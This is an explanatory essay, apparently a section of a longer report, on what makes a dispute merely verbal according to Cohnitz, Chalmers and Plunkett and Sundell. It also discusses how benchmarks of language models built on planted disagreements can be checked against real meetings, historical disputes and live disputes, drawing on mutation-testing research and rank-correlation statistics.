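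### Differences that new terms cannot remove

The teachers can end their dispute by talking separately about the highest average and the most As. Cohnitz calls this a shallow conceptual disagreement. In a deep conceptual disagreement, the parties also mean different things, but separating the meanings doesn't end the dispute.

His definitions rely on the idea of a primary intension, roughly the rule that fixes what a speaker's word applies to, however the world turns out. In his sense, two people disagree if at least one of them believes he cannot accept what the other says, as he interprets it.

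- A disagreement is **shallow** if, among fully rational people, it would disappear once someone explicitly distinguished different primary intensions of the crucial terms. All the parties must be able to grasp these intensions.
- A disagreement is **deep** if the parties use at least one crucial term with different primary intensions and would not have disagreed otherwise, but no distinction of this kind would make the disagreement disappear.

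Both definitions also cover false agreements, such as the one about "Torch". Cohnitz says people are talking past one another in either case, but he reserves "merely verbal dispute" for sincere disputes that come from a shallow disagreement.

He adapts an example from Chalmers to show what a deep disagreement might look like. Two apples lie on a bare table. Humans say there are two objects. Martians say there are three, because it is common sense to them that the pair is a further object. If Martians count every combination of apples, and nobody counts parts of apples, Martians will count 2ⁿ − 1 objects for *n* apples, or 31 for five.

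The two sides could call the things humans count "h-objects" and the things Martians count "m-objects", and then agree that the table holds two h-objects and three m-objects. Cohnitz thinks this might not settle the matter. The human could insist that there are really no m-objects, while the Martian insists that the h-objects are not all there is. Each may have a different basic concept of existence that neither can define in other words, and neither may be able to acquire the other's. Cohnitz argues that they would still be talking past each other, because a difference between concepts, however basic, doesn't give them a fact to disagree about.

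Chalmers's account allows the opposite verdict. His method of elimination leaves room for bedrock disputes, which are produced by what he calls bedrock concepts. His candidates include consciousness, existence, some moral uses of "ought", negation, temporal order, "I" and "now". Bedrock concepts need not be concepts of the most fundamental things in nature. Spin may be a fundamental property of particles, but Chalmers thinks people could restate a dispute about a particle's spin as one about the role the particle and its properties play. If existence is a bedrock concept that humans and Martians share, then they disagree about how many objects there are, and at least one side is wrong. Chalmers does not claim to have settled whether existence is a bedrock concept.

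The same evidence can therefore support opposite diagnoses. Suppose one well-informed person says that only humans are conscious and another says that flies are too. If this difference survived ideal reflection, Cohnitz would conclude that they attach different meanings to "conscious". Chalmers thinks they could still share the same bedrock concept, and one of them could be mistaken. For a word like this, asking each person to classify new cases would not reveal whether they mean the same thing.

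Cohnitz objects that Chalmers is too lenient with philosophers. Their disputes typically involve fundamental terms, so almost none of them would count as verbal. Chalmers replies in effect that few disputes reach bedrock concepts, and he denies that disputes about what counts as "semantic" do. He has no foolproof way to identify a bedrock concept, but one sign is that it keeps appearing in analyses of other concepts and is hard to analyze itself. Cohnitz admits that it would take independent evidence to show that disputes about existence are only conceptual.

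The philosopher Carrie Jenkins might give a third verdict. *Disagreements* (Cohnitz and Marques, 2013) reports her view that people in a merely verbal dispute may be unable to resolve it by changing their vocabulary, because they may lack the words they need. By her standard, the dispute about the apples could be merely verbal even if it never ended.

Designers cannot create a deep disagreement just by writing it into two briefs. Once a brief explains in plain English that every combination of apples counts as an object, both characters can understand the distinction, and the disagreement is shallow. A designer could still script an argument that continues after the characters adopt "h-object" and "m-object". Whether to label that argument verbal would depend on whose philosophy is right, but designers could fairly ask a model to notice that the new terms had not settled the dispute and that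 what remained depended on the word "exist".

### When people care how others use the word

Two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) suppose that the cooks agree about how the chili tastes but have different thresholds for "spicy", so each says something true. Each is also pressing the other to adopt a different threshold, which matters because cooks are less likely to add spice to a dish that everyone calls spicy.

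Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. By using a word in competing ways, the speakers argue, mostly without saying so, about how people should use it in that context. A disagreement about how people already use the word is different, because the cooks could settle it by asking around.

The same thing can happen with the word "torture". Suppose one person follows the United Nations and defines it as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. Another follows the US Justice Department's former practice of requiring pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. They could agree about what waterboarding involves and still disagree about whether it is torture. Even after separating the two senses, they would still have to decide which one should govern the treatment of prisoners.

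Chalmers agrees that questions about what a word ought to mean are substantive, and he gives free will as an example. Someone who thinks that talk of free will helps people judge actions might want the phrase to name a kind of freedom that people have, while someone who thinks it supports retributive punishment might prefer it to name a kind that they lack.

People in a negotiation also have a reason to reject an accurate fix. Plunkett and Sundell discuss an argument on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged among the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. The speakers knew what Secretariat had done, but one used "athlete" only for humans. Listeners associate the word "athlete" with esteem, so a speaker who agreed to stop using it would find it harder to win that esteem for Secretariat.

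Sundell and Plunkett, in *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, suggest that some philosophical debates are negotiations over how to use a word. Billon and Vellozzo (2022) similarly argue that some long-running disputes are implicitly about how best to understand a term, and that settling them can produce theoretical progress. But Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. A model should therefore not assume that everyone who argues about torture is negotiating over the meaning of "torture".

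A designer can easily attach a consequence to a word in a planted case. For example, the kitchen could have a rule that nobody may add pepper to a chili that is already "spicy". A good answer would say that the cooks have different thresholds and still need to decide how hot to make the chili. A test that only rewarded the model for ending the argument would give this answer a low score. Making the characters care about the result is harder, because a model playing Callie will never eat the chili. The designer could have the models play for points, but points are a poor substitute for the stake people have in how a country treats its prisoners.

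### When the meaning is what people are looking for

The philosopher Jeffrey Goodman, whose 2007 account Cohnitz discusses, accepts that agreeing on definitions first can prevent a verbal dispute over some questions. For example, two people who argue about whether God exists can agree beforehand on what they mean by "God". But if they are asking what free will is, agreeing on the meaning of "free will" at the start would skip the investigation.

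Goodman imagines a dispute between Greta, who thinks people act freely and that determinism would rule this out, and Hanna, a compatibilist. Greta offers the case of a kleptomaniac as a counterexample to Hanna's analysis of acting freely, but Hanna thinks the case confirms it. Goodman believes they can still communicate. On his account, two people avoid talking past each other over a term if and only if each is willing to suppose that her own conception of it is wrong and some other conception is right.

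Cohnitz gives a counterexample to Goodman's account. Two stubborn people have the same conception of something, and neither will consider being wrong about it. They understand each other perfectly, but the account implies that they are talking past each other.

Cohnitz also thinks that being open-minded can't give people a shared meaning. If Greta and Hanna have the same implicit understanding of "free", cases like the kleptomaniac can help them improve their theories, as happened with "bachelor". If they don't, they will exchange examples without agreeing on what the examples show. He recommends that they distinguish different senses of acting freely and see whether the dispute goes away.

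Chalmers suggests asking what roles people want something like free will to play, and then what could play them, instead of asking what free will is. He accepts that searching for a definition can bring progress, as it did when mathematicians analysed the concept of a limit. In his view, they discovered which mathematical property could play the role that limits play, for example in characterising continuous functions and derivatives.

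The teachers are not investigating the nature of the best student, but a designer could write other items in which the characters do investigate something. The designer would give each character verdicts on ten cases and a theory that doesn't quite fit them. In one version, the two characters would have the same ten verdicts but different theories, so they would share a meaning and disagree only about how to describe it. In the other, they would keep those theories but differ on four of the verdicts. A model could tell the versions apart only from how the characters respond to cases. An everyday word such as "game" would be safer than "free will", because Chalmers notes that some philosophers may treat "free" as a bedrock term. On that view, different verdicts about freedom could reflect a real disagreement instead of a difference in meaning.

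### Whether the parties mean what they say

Jenkins defines a merely verbal dispute as a sincere apparent dispute between people who do not disagree about its subject matter, and only seem to because they use some relevant piece of language differently. Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, builds on this definition and notes that actors performing a scene would not meet the sincerity condition. Language models following a script seem not to meet it either.

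Cohnitz adds that the parties themselves must think they disagree. On one reading he discusses, the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and W.V. Quine both held that we find out what exists by looking to the best scientific theory, but only Quine was happy to call this "ontology". If both knew that this was their only difference, only onlookers thought they had a dispute. Likewise, a model that writes both teachers' parts has information showing that they agree about the marks.

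An audience can correctly diagnose an argument between two characters in a play. A model reading the teachers' dialogue has the same task, and the diagnosis depends on what the characters believe, regardless of the model that wrote them. The parties' sincerity matters more when a test measures whether a fix satisfies them.

Sincere disputes of a similar kind do arise by accident. Miller gives an example based on a real conversation in a Dublin pub in 2016. Aidan says that Bernie Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote, and Evan says it was 69.8%. Aidan is talking about the Alaskan primary and Evan about the Hawaiian one, and both are right. On Miller's account, both results are common ground, but neither man realises the other is stating one of them. Miller calls the dispute merely verbal, although the two are only thinking of different elections, as the MapTask pair were thinking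 of different parked vans.

A designer could produce sincere disputes by using people. In the proposed version of the Map Task with two different keys, each player would honestly report whether the route crosses a forest, and neither would know that the keys differed. Recruiting people who already use a word differently would be more realistic still, but the designer would then have to discover the two meanings instead of choosing them. That would bring back the uncertainty about the correct answer that planting the difference was meant to remove.

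### Mixed disputes and rejected diagnoses

The simplest constructed cases are entirely verbal, but Chalmers thinks philosophical debates are usually mixed. In his view, verbal disputes affect the literature on almost every "What is X?" question, including those about knowledge, justice and consciousness, but each debate also has substantive elements.

A constructed dispute can easily combine a difference in word meaning with other disagreements. For example, two characters could agree or differ on each of three points: what "free will" means, whether determinism is true, and whether anyone deserves to suffer for doing wrong. That gives 2³ = 8 versions of the argument, including one with no differences. The designer could then test whether models find the difference in meaning less often when the characters also disagree about other things.

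A harder problem is that philosophers may reject the diagnosis that their dispute rests on a difference in word meaning. Physicalism is roughly the view that everything depends on the physical. Some physicalists take "the physical" to mean the properties in a completed physics, whatever those turn out to be. Others add that those properties must not be mental. If a completed physics included a mental property, the first group could still call physicalism true, while the second would have to call it false.

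If the two groups tried the subscript gambit, they might say they agree about physicalism₁ and physicalism₂ but still disagree about which one is *really* physicalism. Chalmers thinks this could be a question about how a community uses the word, which linguists could investigate, but that nothing else important depends on the answer. Even if someone offered a prize for the answer, the judges would only need to find out how people use the word.

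An opponent can insist that "Is physicalism physicalism₁?" is an ordinary question about physicalism, and that the answer is worth knowing like any other truth. Chalmers finds it "fetishistic" to value that truth highly once people know everything else, but he concedes that he can't settle whether such values are objective. A designer could have a character raise the objection and score how well the model responds. The score should not depend on whether the model agrees with Chalmers.

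Even a correct finding that two parties use a word differently may not settle whether they disagree. According to Cohnitz and Marques, Balcerak Jackson argues that people can talk past each other without this by itself showing that their question has no substance. Two metaphysicians could misunderstand each other for years about a question that has a real answer. Becker, in *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, similarly separates "talking past each other" from "not really disagreeing" and thinks that both deserve to be called verbal disputes. A test could therefore ask a model separately whether the parties use a word differently and whether they have anything left to disagree about. The teachers in the original dispute use a word differently and have nothing left to disagree about, but in real disputes philosophers often argue about the second question itself.

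### Which features a designer can build in

| Feature of real disputes | Simple planted case | Can a designer build it in? |
|---|---|---|
| People have no definition, or a wrong one | Accurate definition in a brief | Yes, with examples and a mistaken definition |
| A speaker defers to the community and is wrong about the word | Each party is right in its own sense | Yes, if the dialogue shows whether the speaker defers |
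| New terms may not end the disagreement | Separating the senses ends it | Only in imitation, and philosophers would dispute the label |
| People care how others use the word | Nothing depends on the word | Partly: consequences are easy to add, but real concern is not |
| The meaning is what people are looking for | The meaning is fixed in advance | Yes, for everyday words, with shared or different verdicts on cases |
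| People sincerely disagree | Models follow briefs | Yes, with human participants |
| Verbal and real disagreements mix | One difference, in meaning | Yes, by varying each difference separately |
| People reject the diagnosis for philosophical reasons | The briefs settle the diagnosis | A character can object, but the designer cannot supply an undisputed answer |

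## Testing whether scores carry over to real disputes

Making constructed disputes more lifelike does not show whether a model that does well on them would do well on real ones. Testing this requires running the same models on both. Nobody appears to have done so for verbal disputes, but Liu and colleagues did it for hidden disagreements by trying three models on real work meetings.

### Hidden differences in 18 meetings

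The meetings involved 43 people who were already working together on the subject they discussed, in fields such as machine learning, medical AI and software engineering. Meetings lasted from 9 to 90 minutes. GPT-5.4, Qwen3-8B and the version of Qwen3-8B trained on constructed dialogues each read the transcript and wrote a set of questions. This time the people from the meeting answered them, separately and without knowing which model had written which set. They then judged whether each question they had answered differently revealed a real difference that the meeting had left unresolved. They could reject a question if, for example, they had already discussed the point or the options did not really differ.

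| | Trained 8B model | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on constructed dialogues | 51.8% | 49.5% | 28.0% |
| Recall on constructed dialogues | 53.9% | 57.7% | 23.3% |
| Differences per meeting that at least one participant confirmed | 2.89 | 1.89 | 1.67 |
| Differences per meeting that a majority confirmed | 1.89 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| Differences per meeting that everyone confirmed | 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
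| Share of all confirmed differences found | 52.9% | 37.9% | 31.0% |

The trained model found one more confirmed difference per meeting than GPT-5.4 (95% range 0.28 to 1.67), although the two had not differed significantly on the constructed dialogues. Twenty-seven of the 43 participants chose the trained model's questions as the best of the three sets.

The trained model found 52 confirmed differences in the meetings, against 30 for Qwen3-8B, the same model without the training. This is the best evidence that practice on constructed dialogues helps with real ones, because the two models differ only in their training. Since that training used simulated participants, the gain in real meetings also suggests that the model learned more than how to get simulated participants to give different answers. Asking more questions may explain part of the gain, since training raised the average number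 per constructed dialogue from 2.6 to 4.5. But GPT-5.4 averaged 5.8 questions on the constructed dialogues and found only 34 differences in the meetings.

Scores on the constructed dialogues poorly predicted the gap between GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-8B in real meetings. GPT-5.4 led by more than 21 points of F1 on the constructed dialogues, but found only four more confirmed differences across all 18 meetings. Qwen3-8B led by 13 to 11 on differences that everyone confirmed. GPT-5.4 also had the highest recall on the constructed dialogues, but fell well behind the trained model in the meetings. Two possible explanations have not been tested. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage on the constructed dialogues because it wrote them. It may also have relied more than the other models on the speakers' roles and backgrounds, which the models saw with the constructed dialogues but not in the meetings, where they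 had only the transcript.

Liu and colleagues count a difference if one participant confirms it, because sometimes only the person with the unusual reading can recognise it. The trained model keeps its lead under the stricter rules, so this choice does not affect the main result. However, a participant might have had no view on a point until the question raised it, then picked an option and mistaken the result for a hidden difference. Adding a few questions about details that nobody in the meeting had considered would show how often this happens.

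The last row of the table probably makes all three models look better than they were. Because nobody knows how many differences the meetings contained, Liu and colleagues used the models' combined findings as the total. GPT-5.4 merged the 116 confirmed items into 87 distinct differences, and the published percentages imply that at least 68 of these appeared in only one model's findings. With so little overlap, a fourth model would probably have found differences that these three missed.

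### The mix of differences

Liu and colleagues also sorted the differences from both sources into their six kinds.

| Kind | Meetings | Constructed dialogues | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterial | 31.9% | 23.3% | +8.6 |
| Procedural | 20.7% | 13.3% | +7.4 |
| Definitional | 18.1% | 24.2% | −6.1 |
| Scopal | 16.4% | 18.2% | −1.8 |
| Presuppositional | 7.8% | 4.8% | +3.0 |
| Referential | 2.6% | 15.8% | −13.2 |
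| Other | 2.6% | 0.2% | +2.4 |

The figures for the meetings include only differences the models found, and they count a difference more than once if several models found it. The true mix of differences could be different, especially for kinds that models tend to miss. Referential differences make up only 2.6% of the findings, partly because they are the hardest kind for all three models. But if they were as common in the meetings as in the constructed dialogues, and the models found them at the same rate, they would make up about 10%. The constructed dialogues therefore probably contain too many referential differences.

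Definitional differences, the kind closest to a verbal dispute, made up 21 of the 116 items (18%). With so few cases, the 95% range for that share is about 12% to 26%, so the share could be the same in both sets.

The change in mix does not explain why GPT-5.4 fell behind. Weighting each model's recall on the constructed dialogues by the mix from the meetings gives about 61% for GPT-5.4, 58% for the trained model and 24% for Qwen3-8B. The gaps between the models are almost the same as without the weighting.

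Work meetings are also very different from philosophical disputes. The engineer who studied the wrong version of Torch will find out when he opens the code, and he and the technical lead can both say what they meant and have no reason to defend their readings. Two philosophers who disagree about free will may have argued in print for decades without any event exposing a difference in meaning. Someone has probably already told them that they mean different things, and they will have published replies. The people in the meetings also thought they agreed, whereas people in a verbal dispute start out thinking they disagree.

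### Differences in meaning that nobody planted

Allen and Groth looked for naturally occurring disagreements about meaning between language models and Wikidata. Their judge model, GPT-4o, found them in 4.0% to 26.4% of the entries, depending on the language model tested, averaging 9.7%.

Much of that range reflects how often each model rejected an entry at all.

| Model | Entries rejected | Attributed to meaning | Share of rejections |
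|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 10 | 38% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42 | 11 | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 28 | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 126 | 66 | 52% |

All of these entries are true according to Wikidata, so a weak model that wrongly rejects many of them has more chances to give a reason that sounds like a quibble about a word. For example, Claude 3 Haiku rejected the entry that Mary II "followed" James II as monarch because it said she had "replaced" him. No human validated the labels, so the rates suggest that such cases may exist but don't measure how common they are.

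For their proposed benchmark, Allen and Groth plan to show people a statement and a summary of the relevant Wikipedia page. Anyone who disagrees with the statement will say whether they dispute the fact or the meaning of a term. A panel judging philosophical disputes could answer a similar question.

Marti and colleagues found that people's word meanings vary too. They asked people which animals and which politicians were most alike, then grouped those who gave similar answers about a word, allowing for some inconsistency in each person's answers. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. Over most of the range of actual agreement, people expected about two-thirds of others to share their answer, even when almost nobody did.

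In a second experiment, researchers asked 1,000 people whether certain adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, and found a similar number of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they were split over whether seals are graceful. The researchers acknowledge that some of this disagreement could be about what the adjective means. If so, a model that identified "seal" as the source of the disagreement could have picked the wrong word, and the data would not show the error.

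This variation makes natural control cases hard to find. Two real teachers who both say they judge by the highest average may still differ over whether coursework counts, so a model that reports a difference in meaning might be right. It would be wrong only if it claimed that the difference caused their argument. Most such differences probably never cause an argument, since people talk about seals without trouble. The amount of variation in meaning is therefore weak evidence of how common verbal disputes are.

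The grouping method could, however, help a designer find real people who mean different things by the same word. Under this proposal, the designer would ask many teachers to name the best student in each of several classes, group those who gave similar answers, and pair teachers from different groups. Each pair would then discuss a class on which their groups disagreed. Nobody would have to write a brief or pretend to disagree, but the designer would still need to check that the teachers differed in what they meant by "best" and not just in what they valued.

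### Planted and real faults in software

Software engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. To find out how good a program's tests are, they make many copies of the program, plant a small fault in each, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and count how many of these faults the tests catch. The count is useful only if tests that catch planted faults also catch real ones.

Just, Jalali and colleagues checked this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), using 357 faults that programmers had found and fixed in five large Java programs. For each fault, they compared two sets of tests that were identical except for one test that exposed it. If the set with that test also caught more planted faults, the planted faults counted as a substitute for the real one. This happened for 73% of the real faults. The researchers thought better ways of planting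 faults could cover another 10%, but the remaining 17% had no obvious planted equivalent. In most of those cases, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, and no small change to a correct program would produce the same mistake.

Some philosophical disputes may be similarly impossible to reproduce with briefs, especially those that continue after the parties have distinguished the senses in which they use a word. A designer could estimate how many by collecting real disputes and trying to write briefs for each one.

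Just and colleagues also found that test sets that caught more planted faults tended to catch more real ones. But Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, pointed out that a larger set will catch more faults of both kinds because it contains more tests. When they compared sets of the same size, the correlation was weak, though the sets with the highest scores on planted faults were still significantly better at finding real ones.

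General ability could mislead in the same way in tests of language models. A stronger model will probably do better on constructed disputes, real disputes and almost everything else, so scores on the two kinds of dispute may rise together even if the constructed test measures nothing specific to verbal disputes.

Planted faults can also be easier to find than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve language models review code that describes hardware. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). The real bugs were mistakes made by code-writing models. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that its author meant to look right. The reviewers rejected correct designs at nearly the same rate in both cases (22% and 21%).

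Planted differences in meaning might be too easy to detect, because a clean pair of definitions could stand out from a dialogue like a single wrong symbol in a program. They could also be too hard to detect, since IoA-Suite's dialogues deliberately leave out anything that would reveal a difference. In software, Andrews (2005) found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while automatically generated faults were similar to real ones. The answer can also vary by field. Studies of ordinary software have mostly supported using planted faults in place of real ones, but Ahmed (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, notes that nobody had systematically checked whether this works for deep learning.

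Mahmud also found that six of the original 120 pairs of designs were mislabelled. In each, the supposedly faulty version worked properly and had failed its test only because of how the simulator behaved. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs the models had apparently missed. A few mislabelled disputes could distort a comparison between constructed and real cases just as badly.

### A series of test sets

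A designer could move from constructed disputes to real ones in stages, using five sets of cases. The series is a proposal.

| Set | Example | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit definitions | The two teachers, each with a written definition | The briefs |
| Meanings taught by examples | The same teachers, each shown past winners instead | Their choices in new classes |
| Partly verbal disputes | Teachers with different definitions and different marks | The briefs |
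| Historical disputes | Whether a tomato is a vegetable | Broad agreement afterwards |
| Live disputes | Whether a virus is alive | A panel of experts |

The first three sets should use the same classes and students wherever possible. If a model's score then drops from the first set to the second, the designer knows the missing definitions caused the drop. A drop from the first set to the third would mean the model struggles when people disagree about the facts as well as the meaning of a word.

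Historical disputes are real, but some have become easier to diagnose with time. Marti and colleagues mention an 1893 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes. A botanist would call a tomato a fruit, but the court followed ordinary usage. The two sides could have agreed on every fact about the tomato itself. But money depended on the ruling, so a good answer would also say that the court had to choose a meaning.

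The controversy over *vis viva*, or "living force", looks like another good candidate. From the late seventeenth century, followers of René Descartes measured the force of a moving body as its mass times its speed, while Gottfried Leibniz and his supporters used mass times speed squared. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert dismissed the argument in 1743 as a dispute about words. Modern physics seems to support him, because it uses both momentum, which is close to the first quantity, and kinetic energy, which is half the second.

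But the two sides also disagreed about which quantity stays the same when bodies collide, and that is a question of fact. Suppose a ball with a mass of 1 and a speed of 3 hits a stationary ball with a mass of 2, and they bounce apart without losing energy. The first ball rebounds at a speed of 1 and the second moves off at a speed of 2.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mass × speed | 1 × 3 = 3 | (1 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 5 |
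| Mass × speed² | 1 × 3² = 9 | (1 × 1²) + (2 × 2²) = 9 |

Leibniz's quantity stays the same, but Descartes's does not. Momentum also stays the same, but only because motions in opposite directions have opposite signs, which they did not in Descartes's measure. The controversy was therefore partly verbal, and a designer who followed d'Alembert and labelled it wholly verbal would mark "partly verbal" wrong even though it is the better answer.

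The historical set also needs substantive disputes, to count how often a model wrongly blames a difference in word meaning. For example, geologists who argued about whether the continents move meant much the same thing by "move", and evidence eventually settled the question. Models will have read about all of these cases, so the designer should disguise them and change the facts in some, as with James's squirrel.

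For live disputes, the designer should publish the panel's full vote, not just the majority's answer. Suppose that seven of ten experts call a dispute verbal, two call it partly verbal and one calls it substantive. Two experts picked at random would agree only 49% of the time, but a model that answered "verbal" would agree with 70% of the panel. Its score would be higher than a typical expert's even if it had only learned which answer was popular. Asking the model to predict the split would show whether it can also detect that the case is controversial. The panel should include philosophers with different views about what makes a dispute verbal, because agreement among philosophers who share a view would mean little.

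Real disputes also tend to be longer than constructed ones and involve more people. To keep the format from affecting the comparison, the designer could write some of the teachers' disputes as exchanges of articles and condense some historical ones into short dialogues.

### What would count as carrying over

The simplest requirement is that the models come in roughly the same order on constructed and real disputes. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. If d is the difference between a model's two positions and n is the number of models, then, when there are no ties,

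ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation ρ is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 on average if they are unrelated. With eight models, ρ must reach about 0.74 to differ from zero at the 5% level. The meeting study's three models are too few to reach that level, because even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six.

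Passing with eight models is weak evidence. Suppose the best model on constructed disputes comes fifth on real ones, the next four each move up a place, and the rest stay where they are. The sum of d² is 16 + 4 = 20, so ρ is about 0.76, which is high enough to pass. But anyone who chose the top model on the constructed test would get only the fifth best on real disputes. The 95% range for the true correlation would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.96. With 20 models, the threshold falls to about 0.45 and the estimate becomes more precise, although models from the same company may be too similar to count as separate evidence.

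A low correlation would not prove that the constructed test had failed either, because if each test has few cases, its ranking will partly reflect luck. Suppose each test's scores would have a correlation of only 0.7 with its scores on a new set of cases. Even if both tests measured exactly the same ability, the correlation between them would be about √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.7, just under the threshold for eight models. The designer should therefore measure how stable each ranking is before comparing the two.

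To allow for general ability, the designer can also give the models an ordinary test of reading and reasoning. Let r be the correlation between the scores on constructed and real disputes, and let a and b be their correlations with the general test. The correlation that remains after allowing for general ability is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If scores on the constructed test and on real disputes have a correlation (r) of 0.80, but a general test has a correlation of 0.85 with each (a and b), then controlling for the general test leaves a correlation of only about 0.28. The general test would also predict performance on real disputes slightly better than the constructed test does. These numbers are invented, and eight models are too few to estimate the remaining correlation reliably.

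The designer can get clearer evidence by training the same model on constructed disputes and testing it before and after, as in the meeting study. The designer should compare it with a copy given the same amount of training on other dialogues, to rule out the effect of extra practice at reading conversations. If only the model trained on constructed disputes improves on historical and live disputes, something specific to verbal disputes has carried over. The designer should also check for false alarms, because the model could learn to call every dispute verbal.

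The kinds of mistake a model makes should also carry over. A model that calls the teachers' partly verbal disputes wholly verbal should tend to say the same of the *vis viva* dispute, as d'Alembert did. If it does not, its errors on the constructed cases may come from how the designer wrote those cases.

If every model scores about 20 points lower on real disputes but the order stays the same, the constructed test can still help someone choose between models. They would need the historical and live cases to estimate how often the chosen model will be right about a real dispute.
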